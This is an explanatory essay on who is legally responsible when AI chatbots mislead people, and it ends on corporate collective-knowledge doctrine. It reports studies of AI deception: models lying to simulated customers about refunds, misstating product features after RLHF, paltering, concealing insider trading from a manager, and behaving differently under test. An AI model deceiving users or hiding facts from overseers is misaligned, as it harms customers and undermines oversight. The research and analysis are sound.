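# Who is responsible when an AI system misleads: developers, deployers and users

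## What is a deceptive AI output, and who has a hand in producing it?

Responsibility for misleading AI outputs becomes a legal and ethical problem when a statement from an AI system gives someone a false belief, harm follows, and several parties contributed to the statement. Most of these systems are chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and generate replies to what people type. Banks, airlines and shops use them to answer customers. The law on false statements is far older and developed around people who chose their own words, such as a seller describing a horse or a director signing a prospectus. Nobody chooses the words of a chatbot's reply, but several parties influence them. One company trained the model, another may have instructed it, and a customer asked the question, possibly without any of them knowing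 what the others did.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides what the training rewards. The deployer offers the model to people in a product or service, usually with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions to the model that the user normally does not see. The user is the person who asks the system questions or gives it instructions. Each of the three can bias an answer, and researchers can test their influence separately.

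One company often fills two of the roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so it is both developer and deployer. A bank that rents a model for its customer-service chat is only a deployer. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for US practitioners, calls a company that both builds and hosts a model an "operator" and a company like the bank an "integrator". Unlike a company that only builds a model, operators and integrators have extra control over the model's behaviour and can see its conversations with users, both of which matter a good deal when assigning blame.

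The EU AI Act defines these roles differently. Under *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A bank that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own brand may therefore be a provider, even if it did none of the training. A solicitor who consults a chatbot at work may be a deployer, though most people would call her a user.

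The user is often the person misled, but some users mislead others with AI. A landlord who knows a flat is damp might ask a chatbot for a listing that hides it, and the tenants would be the victims. Just Security treats this kind of deliberate deception as the most straightforward case for criminal law. The user's guilt depends on what the user did and intended, and help from an AI system doesn't change that, just as help from a human accomplice wouldn't.

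### False, misleading and deceptive

An AI output is false if it states something untrue. It is misleading if it tends to create a false belief, whether through falsehood, omission or emphasis, and whether or not anyone intended it. An output can therefore be true and still leave its reader seriously mistaken. It can also be false without misleading anyone, as when a chatbot writes a short story.

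In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort misleading outputs by how they mislead. Fabrication is the invention of false content, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. Omission leaves out something relevant and true. "Pragmatic distortion" is their term for a technically true statement that misleads through framing, selective emphasis or implication. The team reviewed 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and found that all of them tested fabrication but only nine tested omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main focus. A developer could therefore release a model that scores well on most of these tests but still misleads people with true statements.

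Calling an output "deceptive" implies that somebody had a purpose, or at least a guilty state of mind, which is hard to tell from the words alone. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce this same output for different reasons. It may lack the facts and fill the gap with something plausible. It may have contrary evidence but go along with the user because its training rewarded agreement, a tendency known as sycophancy. Or it may be pursuing an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

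Shi and colleagues call all of these deception, "behavioral" where the error is a side effect of training and "strategic" where the model selected the output to advance an objective. Their definition, taken from earlier work by Park and colleagues, requires only that outputs systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. That is sensible for engineers, who can then measure the problem without first settling whether models have intentions. It is less useful for assigning blame, because it leaves out the disputed question of whether there was a purpose or guilty knowledge behind the output. Until someone has shown either, "misleading" is the safer word. The purpose or knowledge does not have to be the model's. If a deployer writes a system prompt to hide a defect, the resulting answers are deceptive whatever goes on inside the model.

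### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade states of mind, roughly from strict liability through negligence, recklessness and knowledge to intent. Suppose a dealer sells a used car whose odometer shows too few kilometres. Under strict liability, he must compensate the buyer even if he had no way of finding out. Under negligence, he is liable only if a careful dealer would have checked the service book and he did not. He is reckless if he suspected the reading was wrong and sold the car anyway. He has knowledge if he was sure the reading was wrong, and intent if he meant to fool the buyer. If he didn't open the service book because he could guess what was in it, lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts can treat it as proof of knowledge.

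Criminal law mostly requires the higher levels of fault. Most ordinary US criminal statutes require knowledge, according to Just Security, and liability for helping with someone else's crime generally requires an intent that it succeed. But disputes about misleading statements are more often civil, and the fault required in civil cases varies widely from claim to claim.

### Four claims and what each requires

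Deceit is the civil claim for fraud, and its modern English form comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889), a case about a tramway company. In 1883 the directors of the company, in Plymouth, issued a prospectus stating that "the company has the right to use steam or mechanical motive power". The company's Act of Parliament allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused consent for all but certain portions of the line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors. The House of Lords accepted that the prospectus was inaccurate but ruled against him because it found that the directors had honestly believed it.

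Lord Herschell's speech in that case set the test. A false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter. Carelessness alone is not fraud, and an honest belief defeats the claim even if the grounds for it were poor. But poor grounds are evidence that the speaker did not really hold the belief, and Lord Herschell regarded a person who shuts his eyes to the facts as just as fraudulent as a liar. Motive is irrelevant, so a statement can be fraudulent even if the speaker did not want to cheat anyone.

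*ECO3 Capital Ltd & Ors v Ludsin Overseas Ltd* (2013), a summary by the London barristers' chambers Maitland Chambers, lists the elements of deceit: a false representation to the claimant, knowledge that it is false or recklessness about whether it is, an intention that the claimant should rely on it, and actual reliance that causes loss. A half-truth can count as a false representation if what it omits makes the rest false.

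Negligent misrepresentation requires less fault than deceit. Lord Herschell saw good reasons to make carelessness in a prospectus actionable, but thought only the legislature could do it. Parliament did so in 1890, and in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) the House of Lords accepted that careless words could give rise to a claim more widely. In most common-law countries the claimant must now show a relationship close enough to create a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance, and loss. A claim of this kind succeeded against Air Canada in 2024 over its chatbot's wrong advice on fares.

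Defamation law protects reputation, so the injured person is usually someone other than the user. A claim centers on a damaging statement about an identifiable person that reaches at least one other person. The degree of fault required depends on the country. English law has traditionally required no proof of fault and leaves the publisher to prove that the statement is true. In the United States, a private person must generally show at least negligence, while a public official or public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that overhears its owner complaining about a coworker and posts vicious lies about the coworker online. The coworker might sue the owner, who might in turn blame the manufacturer,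 but it would be hard to find anyone who meant to say what the assistant posted.

Consumer-protection law defines deception with almost no reference to what the deceiver knew or intended. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), bans deceptive practices in commerce. The *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) defines a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about the product. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 takes a similar approach and covers factually correct information whose overall presentation deceives.

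That list deliberately omits intent. The Tenth Circuit (2005), a US federal appeals court, explained why in a case about Freecom, a group of companies selling vending-machine businesses. Their sales pitch promised about $80 a month per machine, but an independent operator testified to an average of $18, and the companies' own market surveyor put the figure in the low thirties. The court reasoned that Section 5 exists mainly to protect the public rather than to punish wrongdoers, so the FTC need not prove an intent to deceive. Nor must it prove that any consumer relied on the claim or lost money, since otherwise it could never step in early.

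Fault does come back in when the FTC pursues an individual behind the company. For an order to stop, the Tenth Circuit required only that the person took part in the practice or had authority to control it. To make that person pay consumers back, the FTC had to show that he knew or should have known of the misrepresentations. (The Supreme Court closed the particular route to repayment used in that case in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.)

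To apply this old statute to AI, the FTC (2026) asked in July for comments on a proposed policy under which companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, reads the proposal as covering more than ideology. On its reading, intentionally steering outputs away from what users reasonably expect may be deceptive whatever the developer's motive, but inaccurate outputs alone are not a violation. A deliberate choice would then matter to a claim that does not formally require one. Many cases would also fall between deliberate steering and simple inaccuracy, because a company can deliberately reward one quality in a model's answers and get a misleading answer it never chose.

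### The cancellation fee

An invented case falls in that middle ground. A company sells a subscription with a 120-euro cancellation fee and answers its customers through a chatbot that runs on another company's model. The developer's training rewards reassuring answers. Its testers know this but have never heard of the subscription. The deployer's marketing team has written "stress flexibility; do not raise fees unless asked" into the system prompt, but nobody on the team has read the cancellation terms. The legal team knows about the fee but has never seen the system prompt. A user asks, "So I can leave whenever I like?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, you can cancel at any time."

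The answer is literally true, but it misleads, because a person who asks that question and hears an unqualified yes may well conclude that leaving is free. The literal truth would not help much under the FTC's approach, because if a seller's claim conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC also presumes that information about cost is material and warns that fine print may not correct a misleading impression. A US agency would not police a sale in euros, but the European directive supports a similar conclusion. So there is a decent case for consumer deception even if nobody intended to mislead.

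Deceit is much harder to prove. In *Derry v Peek* the House of Lords examined the evidence of five directors one by one and could not find fraud in any of them. Here, the testers know about the model's tendency to reassure, the marketers know about the instruction, and the lawyers know about the fee, but none of them knows enough to see that this user will be misled. The marketers look the most exposed, since they wrote "do not raise fees" and so must have at least thought about fees. A claimant would argue that they deliberately avoided considering whether users would be misled. But they also told the chatbot to discuss fees when asked, and could fairly say that they expected it to recognise such a question.

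Lord Halsbury, who sat in *Derry v Peek*, regretted that the court had not heard from the draftsman of the prospectus. In this case, there is no draftsman to call as a witness. A similar problem has long arisen with companies, because the relevant knowledge is usually spread among a company's staff, and here it is spread across two companies. Who, if anyone, is culpable for the user's false belief and 120-euro bill, when nobody planned either?

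## How do training, system prompts and user inputs each make an output misleading?

The chatbot's answer about the cancellation fee had three possible sources: a model trained to reassure, an instruction not to raise fees, and a question that invited a yes. Researchers can separate influences like these by changing one at a time. Most of their experiments use invented scenarios and simulated customers, so the exact rates will not carry over to a real dispute. But they show that each influence can affect the answer, and that the same instruction can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

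### Training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. In post-training, developers adjust it with examples, human ratings and scored tasks until it answers questions usefully. Both stages can produce hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

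Pretraining can leave a model prone to errors about facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that after pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

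Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.9.

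Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, that deducts points for wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers, rather than abstentions, among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In October and November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The Gemini models ran at a lower effort setting than the other two, so the comparison is not perfectly even, but the gap between 4% and 59% suggests that developers can influence how often their models guess.

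A model with a higher hallucination rate can still give users fewer wrong answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time, slightly less often than one that answers 50% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. Published figures can also change quickly. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for its Astra model in September and found that the stated hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

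Training on human preferences can also make outputs misleading, because an answer can please a rater without being true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and reward the main model for answers that score well. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of the causes of hallucination that raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

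In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this weakness on people. They hired 35 evaluators to judge a model's answers about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, but correctness barely improved. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

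These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still consider it clearly true, in theory and in practice, that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

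Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. They simulated a shop in which the customer could see only prices, while the assistant had some or all of the product details. The customer wanted a particular feature, which the assistant's data could confirm, rule out or leave unknown. Before RLHF, the model Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was present in 12% of the cases where it was absent and 21% of those where its presence was unknown. After RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, the figures rose to 68% and 85%. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the model had mostly stopped reporting the facts faithfully, without becoming much more confused about them.

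The training also increased paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Paltering became the most harmful to customers' choices of the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues measured. However, human evaluators agreed only slightly better than chance about which answers contained such language, so I trust the counts of false feature claims more. The RLHF experiments also used small models and rewarded them for pleasing the customer immediately. A developer that also rewarded accuracy might get quite different results.

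Training a model to sell can have a similar effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives the example of a trained model whose sales pitch named silicone as a product's material, although the product description never mentioned it. Before that training, the model's pitch made no claim about materials.

### System prompts

A deployer may be unable to retrain a model, but it can change the model's behaviour with a few lines of text. To measure the effect on honesty, researchers need to tell a lie from a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used neutral questions to establish what each model consistently said about a fact, then used a "pressure prompt" to give the model a reason to say something else. It counted a response as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer, whether or not the neutral answer was true.

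Among the leading models listed, the share of lies on about 1,500 examples ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were no more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 12 and 9 percentage points, so a deployer's prompt can also make a model somewhat more honest.

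All these models are now old, and MASK does not isolate the deployer's influence. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in some MASK examples a system prompt supplies private facts and encourages a false story, while others are simply requests for disinformation. MASK also does not cover omissions, which are the main problem with the cancellation answer.

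KnownLieBench, a benchmark from August 2026, is closer to ordinary customer service. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes using it to test 18 models in eight areas, including refunds, insurance claims and subscription cancellations. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model could work out from the policy and the customer's record what the company owed. They then ran the case with different system prompts. One gave the model a private business reason to withhold what the customer was owed, without mentioning lying. Another told it to deny the claim and invent an explanation.

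On average, the models lied in about a quarter of conversations when they had only the business reason and in 69% when they had the instruction. The averages hide most of what is interesting. These are the rates for six of the models, with a simulated customer who began with a medium level of trust:

| Model | Business reason only | Instructed to lie |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0% |
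| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 86% |

If a deployer gave each model a reason to protect revenue, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would thus lie in about half of these conversations and GPT-5.5 in none. Each figure rests on at most 64 conversations, so small differences mean little, but this difference is large. Training can also weaken the effect of a prompt. In KnownLieBench, a few smaller models lied less under the business incentive after being trained towards honesty. Training that favoured the company did not significantly increase lying.

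A product's quality can have more effect than the system prompt on how often a sales chatbot misleads buyers. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave six models the role of a seller who knew a product's defects, and had a scripted buyer ask five factual questions. They separately varied the system prompt (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), the reward for success and the quality of the product. Quality affected the rate of false or misleading answers over three times as strongly as either the prompt or the reward. The incentive to mislead was greatest when an honest answer would lose the sale. A deployer's choice of what a chatbot sells therefore affects how honest its answers are.

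Commercial testing could make this worse. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports an experiment with 20 seller personalities, from "sell at all costs" to one that valued long-term customer relationships. The more honest sellers received worse sales scores. A company that tried many prompts and kept the one that sold the most could easily end up with a dishonest chatbot, even if no one there had asked for dishonesty or read a false answer.

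Deployers do not fully control what a model says, though. In the sales tests in *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), some models occasionally offered discounts that were not in their scripts, despite explicit instructions to follow the guidelines. These misleading promises went against the system prompt, so something else must have caused them.

The clearest examples outside the laboratory come from xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and tighten its review of changes to them.

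In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code outside the model, which added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and that the update was independent of the underlying model. This is good evidence that the prompt made the difference, although xAI was investigating itself. Training may still have played a part, because a model trained differently might have ignored the same lines. Users contributed too, because the instruction to reflect their tone gave hostile posts more influence over the replies.

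### User inputs

Users can influence an answer through what they ask, how they phrase it and what they appear to believe. In a classic 2023 study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues found that a user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27%. They proposed that models learn to agree with users because the people who rate answers for training prefer agreement. The models they tested are long out of date, but this explanation still connects the user's wording to the developer's training.

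A user who states a political view can also get a more misleading answer without asking for one. When Liang and colleagues added left-leaning or right-leaning introductions to political questions, paltering by Llama-3.3-70b rose from 0% to 19% of answers, and empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%. The test did not count how often the model took the user's side, so it does not quite measure sycophancy.

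In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models the role of a trading system that had used an insider tip, then asked whether they had received non-public information. He varied whether the manager reading the report already knew about the tip. In Gemma 4 26B, her ignorance increased the preference for concealment by 59 percentage points when the question was framed positively, but by only 8 points when it was framed negatively. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the increases were 25 points and 1 point. Someone who tested only one wording could badly misjudge how strongly these models preferred concealment.

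In KnownLieBench, greater initial trust from a simulated customer hardly changed how often models lied, but it made the lies more likely to succeed. Among the 11 models that lied most under the business incentive, the share of successful lies rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. Trusting customers checked the policy less often and were more likely to lose out because of a false statement they had not caused. Real people may behave differently from simulated customers.

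The user has done nothing wrong. "So I can leave whenever I like?" is a normal way to ask, even if a more neutral wording would have led the system to mention the fee.

### Testing one layer at a time

These experiments suggest a general way to investigate misleading outputs, which is to hold two layers fixed, vary the third, and compare how often the outputs mislead. For the cancellation answer, a tester could ask the same question 100 times with the line about fees in the system prompt and 100 times without it. If 60 answers omit the fee when the line is present and 20 omit it when the line is absent, the line raises the omission rate by about 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The tester could then restore the line and change the model, or keep the line and the original model and change the question to "What does it cost to cancel?"

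The effects of training, system prompts and user inputs may not simply add together. The business incentive prompt in KnownLieBench had no measurable effect on some models and a very large effect on others, so its effect is only meaningful for a given model. Using such measurements to divide responsibility is a further problem.

The tester's choice of replacement for the original layer also matters. Removing a line from a prompt is simple. To test the effect of training, the tester would ideally compare the same model before and after the reward in question. Liang and colleagues could do this because they had both versions, but a customer in a dispute will rarely have either. Substituting another company's model shows that a different product would have answered differently, but not which of the developer's many choices was responsible.

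A dispute before the US midterm elections shows why the effects of training, system prompts and user inputs need separating. NPR reported in November 2026 on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface rather than the version ordinary users see. The nonprofit replied that the web version had given comparable results.

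If the error rates were the same, the missing safeguards would not explain Claude's errors, and investigators should look instead at the model or at features both versions shared. Anthropic's objection was still fair, because a test through the developer interface may reveal something about the model but not much about the product. Researchers could settle this by asking both versions the same questions at the same time, with enough repetition to rule out chance.

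Outsiders often cannot see the system prompt, so they may think they have changed only the question when the deployer has also changed its instructions. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF* that developers update models, safety layers and system prompts after release, while companies using them change the documents and instructions they supply. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later. A reliable test after a complaint would need the original model version, prompt, documents and settings, and a company that kept no record of them may be unable to reproduce its chatbot's mistake.

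Testers also need to use the right task. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how often each manipulated others in five settings, and found almost no correlation between the rankings. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. So a good score on an honesty test built for another task is weak evidence that a model will be honest about cancellation fees. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, according to research that Shi and colleagues review, so even the right task may produce unusually good answers.

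Finally, the same model can give different answers to the same question. It scores each possible next piece of text, and the software often picks among them partly at random. We therefore cannot tell from a single transcript whether a bad answer is a rare accident or one of thousands like it.

### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

Randomness can also make an output look deceptive even if nothing in the system selected it in order to deceive. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it will admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and does not admit it. This looks like a cover-up, but the tosses are independent, and neither has anything to do with what the listener believes.

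Shkolnikov argues that researchers make several mistakes of this kind. They may take a model's later explanation as proof of an earlier plan, although the model may have produced the explanation only when asked. They may assume that a model favoured a false answer that was actually selected at random. Even if the model did favour that answer, the cause might be simple error rather than any advantage from misleading someone. And if the model favoured it because it would mislead, the strategy may have come from the prompt or the training data.

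He tested the point about random selection by showing models a factual record, such as an equipment log, and asking a yes-or-no question about it. He measured which answer each model scored higher before the software chose one. The software sometimes chose the false answer even when the model had scored the true one higher. In most cases, the software's settings had already excluded the false answer. Where the settings left it available, about one response in five was false.

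This makes a false statement weaker evidence that the model is deceptive, but someone is still responsible for the statement because the settings were a choice. If a developer or deployer can exclude unlikely false answers and chooses not to, that is a product decision like any other.

Shkolnikov does not attribute every apparent deception to chance. In the insider-trading experiment, both models favoured concealment more strongly when the manager did not already know about the tip, so the chance to mislead her affected their preference. He accepts this as evidence of a mechanism connected to deception, but denies that it shows a deceptive goal of the model's own, because the prompt had supplied the role and the situation. He tested only two models and leaves open whether others could develop a deceptive strategy for themselves.

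His most useful result for assigning responsibility comes from comparing two versions of the prompt. One gave the model a goal, to preserve the gains from the trade, and explained that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. The other added a tactic, to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A deployer that writes the tactic into the prompt therefore contributes more to the concealment than one that only sets the goal.

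## Can a company know something that none of its employees knows in full?

If a system prompt tells a chatbot how to conceal something, its author probably knew there was something to conceal. The cancellation prompt is less revealing. The marketers who wrote it had never read the terms, and the lawyers who knew about the fee had never seen the prompt. If one employee had known both things, a court would readily treat the company as knowing them too. There is an old dispute over whether a court can combine what two departments know. The leading cases are American and involve a bank, a trucking company and a government contractor.

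### Imputation

A company can act and learn only through people, so under the rule of imputation, what employees do and know in the course of their work counts as what the company does and knows. US criminal law applies this rule, often called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), only when the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

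Judges once doubted that a company could commit a crime. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that a corporation could not, although its members could. The US Supreme Court rejected that view in 1909, when a railway company argued that it could not be guilty of paying illegal rebates. Crudo and Schalkwyk (2017), in *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*, recount that the Court borrowed an argument from a legal treatise that if a company can level mountains and run trains, it can also intend to do so. The Court saw no good reason why companies should not answer for "the knowledge and purposes of their agents".

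Imputation works well if one agent knows everything that matters. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, give an example in which nobody does. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows about a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but A believed it and B did not make it. With imputation alone, a prosecutor could not show that the company knowingly made a false statement, because no employee had a guilty state of mind to attribute to the company.

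The collective knowledge doctrine fills this gap by treating a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. The company would then know about both the certificate and the conflict. Courts have been much more reluctant to find that this combined knowledge makes the company a liar.

### Thirty-one withdrawals

The best-known case on the doctrine concerned the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from the same branch. Each time he gave a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the money in one lump sum. Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days. The bank reported none of McDonough's withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

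Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella. All three individuals won acquittals, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions in an opinion by Judge Bownes (1987), in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*

The prosecution had to prove that the bank "willfully" failed to file the reports. This meant proving both that it knew about the duty to report and that it specifically intended to break the law. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find each of these in two ways:

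| What the jury had to find | Through one employee | Through the bank as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An employee knew that such withdrawals required a report | Several employees each knew part of the requirement, and together they knew all of it |
| Wilfulness | An employee wilfully failed to file | The failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference" |

She used three imaginary employees to explain how a bank could know something collectively. If A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". For instance, one employee might know that large withdrawals had to be reported, and another that several cheques could make up one withdrawal. Each employee in her example knew part of a legal rule, and the jury could combine those parts only to decide whether the bank knew its duty.

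The prosecution had to prove wilfulness separately. To decide whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent, the jurors were to consider what it had done to inform its employees of the law and check that they complied, how it had responded to warnings, and how it carried out its own policies. If its employees had only failed to share what they knew, the bank might be found to know its duty under the A, B and C instruction and still be innocent.

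The First Circuit approved both parts of the instruction. It could accept indifference as a form of wilfulness because the Supreme Court had already done so for regulatory offences, where a company has a specific duty and disregards it. Most frauds are not breaches of such a duty, so a prosecutor could not assume that indifference would be enough to prove fraud.

### Why add the pieces together?

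Bownes reasoned that companies "compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing their operations into parts. If a court considered only what each employee knew, a large company could escape liability because it had divided the work. He drew on earlier cases about trucking companies, including one in which divided knowledge probably mattered more than it did at the bank.

The trucking company T.I.M.E.-D.C. had an absenteeism problem at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia. In 1972 it began sending an "unexcused absence" letter to drivers who called in sick without medical proof, but it explained the policy only by word of mouth. In September the wife of a driver named Loring Nail told the dispatcher that her husband had hurt his back. In October the wife of another driver, Carlton Brown, reported that her husband had an ear infection. Both men were worried about the letter, so each then called the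 dispatcher and asked to work after all. Brown drove 110 miles before he became too ill to continue.

Federal rules prohibited companies from letting drivers work when illness made it unsafe. In *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.*, Judge Dalton (1974) found the company guilty over one driver, Brown, but not over another, Nail, although the same dispatcher had spoken to both. He distinguished the two because the drivers' union had filed a grievance before Brown's trip. The grievance alerted the company to widespread concern about the letters, so it could no longer take a sick driver's change of mind at face value. Dalton held that a company "cannot plead innocence" on the ground that no single employee had all the information. He based a separate finding of wilfulness on the company's "hands-off" attitude to the safety rule, and fined it $100.

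Under imputation alone, a company also has an incentive to limit what each employee knows, because prosecutors will then find it harder to locate one person who knew enough. The law-review article *Functional Corporate Knowledge* points out that the collective knowledge doctrine reverses this incentive. If a court will combine what different employees know, a company gains nothing by keeping that information divided, so it may as well combine the information itself and act on it.

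### Did the bank's conviction depend on it?

Bank of New England made the doctrine famous, which is odd because individual employees seem to have known enough on their own. Both head tellers knew about McDonough's withdrawals and about the duty to file reports. In May 1983, the bank had sent all head tellers and branch managers a memo instructing them to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. Another teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer".

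In the case itself, one teller took all the cheques and handed over all the cash, so the court did not need to combine several tellers' observations to establish what had happened at the counter. Retellings can make the information seem more scattered than it was. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, describes a customer who used a different teller for each part of a transaction, so that none of them saw the total.

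Nyquist and colleagues, who work for the law firm Covington & Burling, conclude that the First Circuit seems to have relied on ordinary imputation, based on Murphy's intent. This reading suits companies, and it slightly oversimplifies the case. Wong described one deliberate failure to file, while the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts and acquitted Murphy. Bownes also accepted a basis for finding intent that did not depend on Murphy. Because the withdrawals looked so suspicious, the jury could treat the staff's failure even to ask about reporting them as flagrant indifference. We can't tell from the verdict which basis the jurors used.

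The case is therefore good authority that a court may combine employees' knowledge, but weak evidence that doing so changes results. That may explain why accounts of the doctrine's success differ so much. Elliott reports that most federal appeals circuits have adopted it, while the law professor Diamantis reports in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* that few courts have. A court can more easily endorse the doctrine in principle than convict a company when every employee was innocent.

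### From three facts to a fourth

Diamantis identifies a logical problem with the doctrine. Suppose a customer withdraws $5,500 at each of two branches of a bank, and the teller at each branch knows only about the withdrawal made there. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. If we add these up, the bank knows three facts, but it does not yet know that it has to file a report, because someone must first match the customers, add the withdrawals and compare the total with the threshold.

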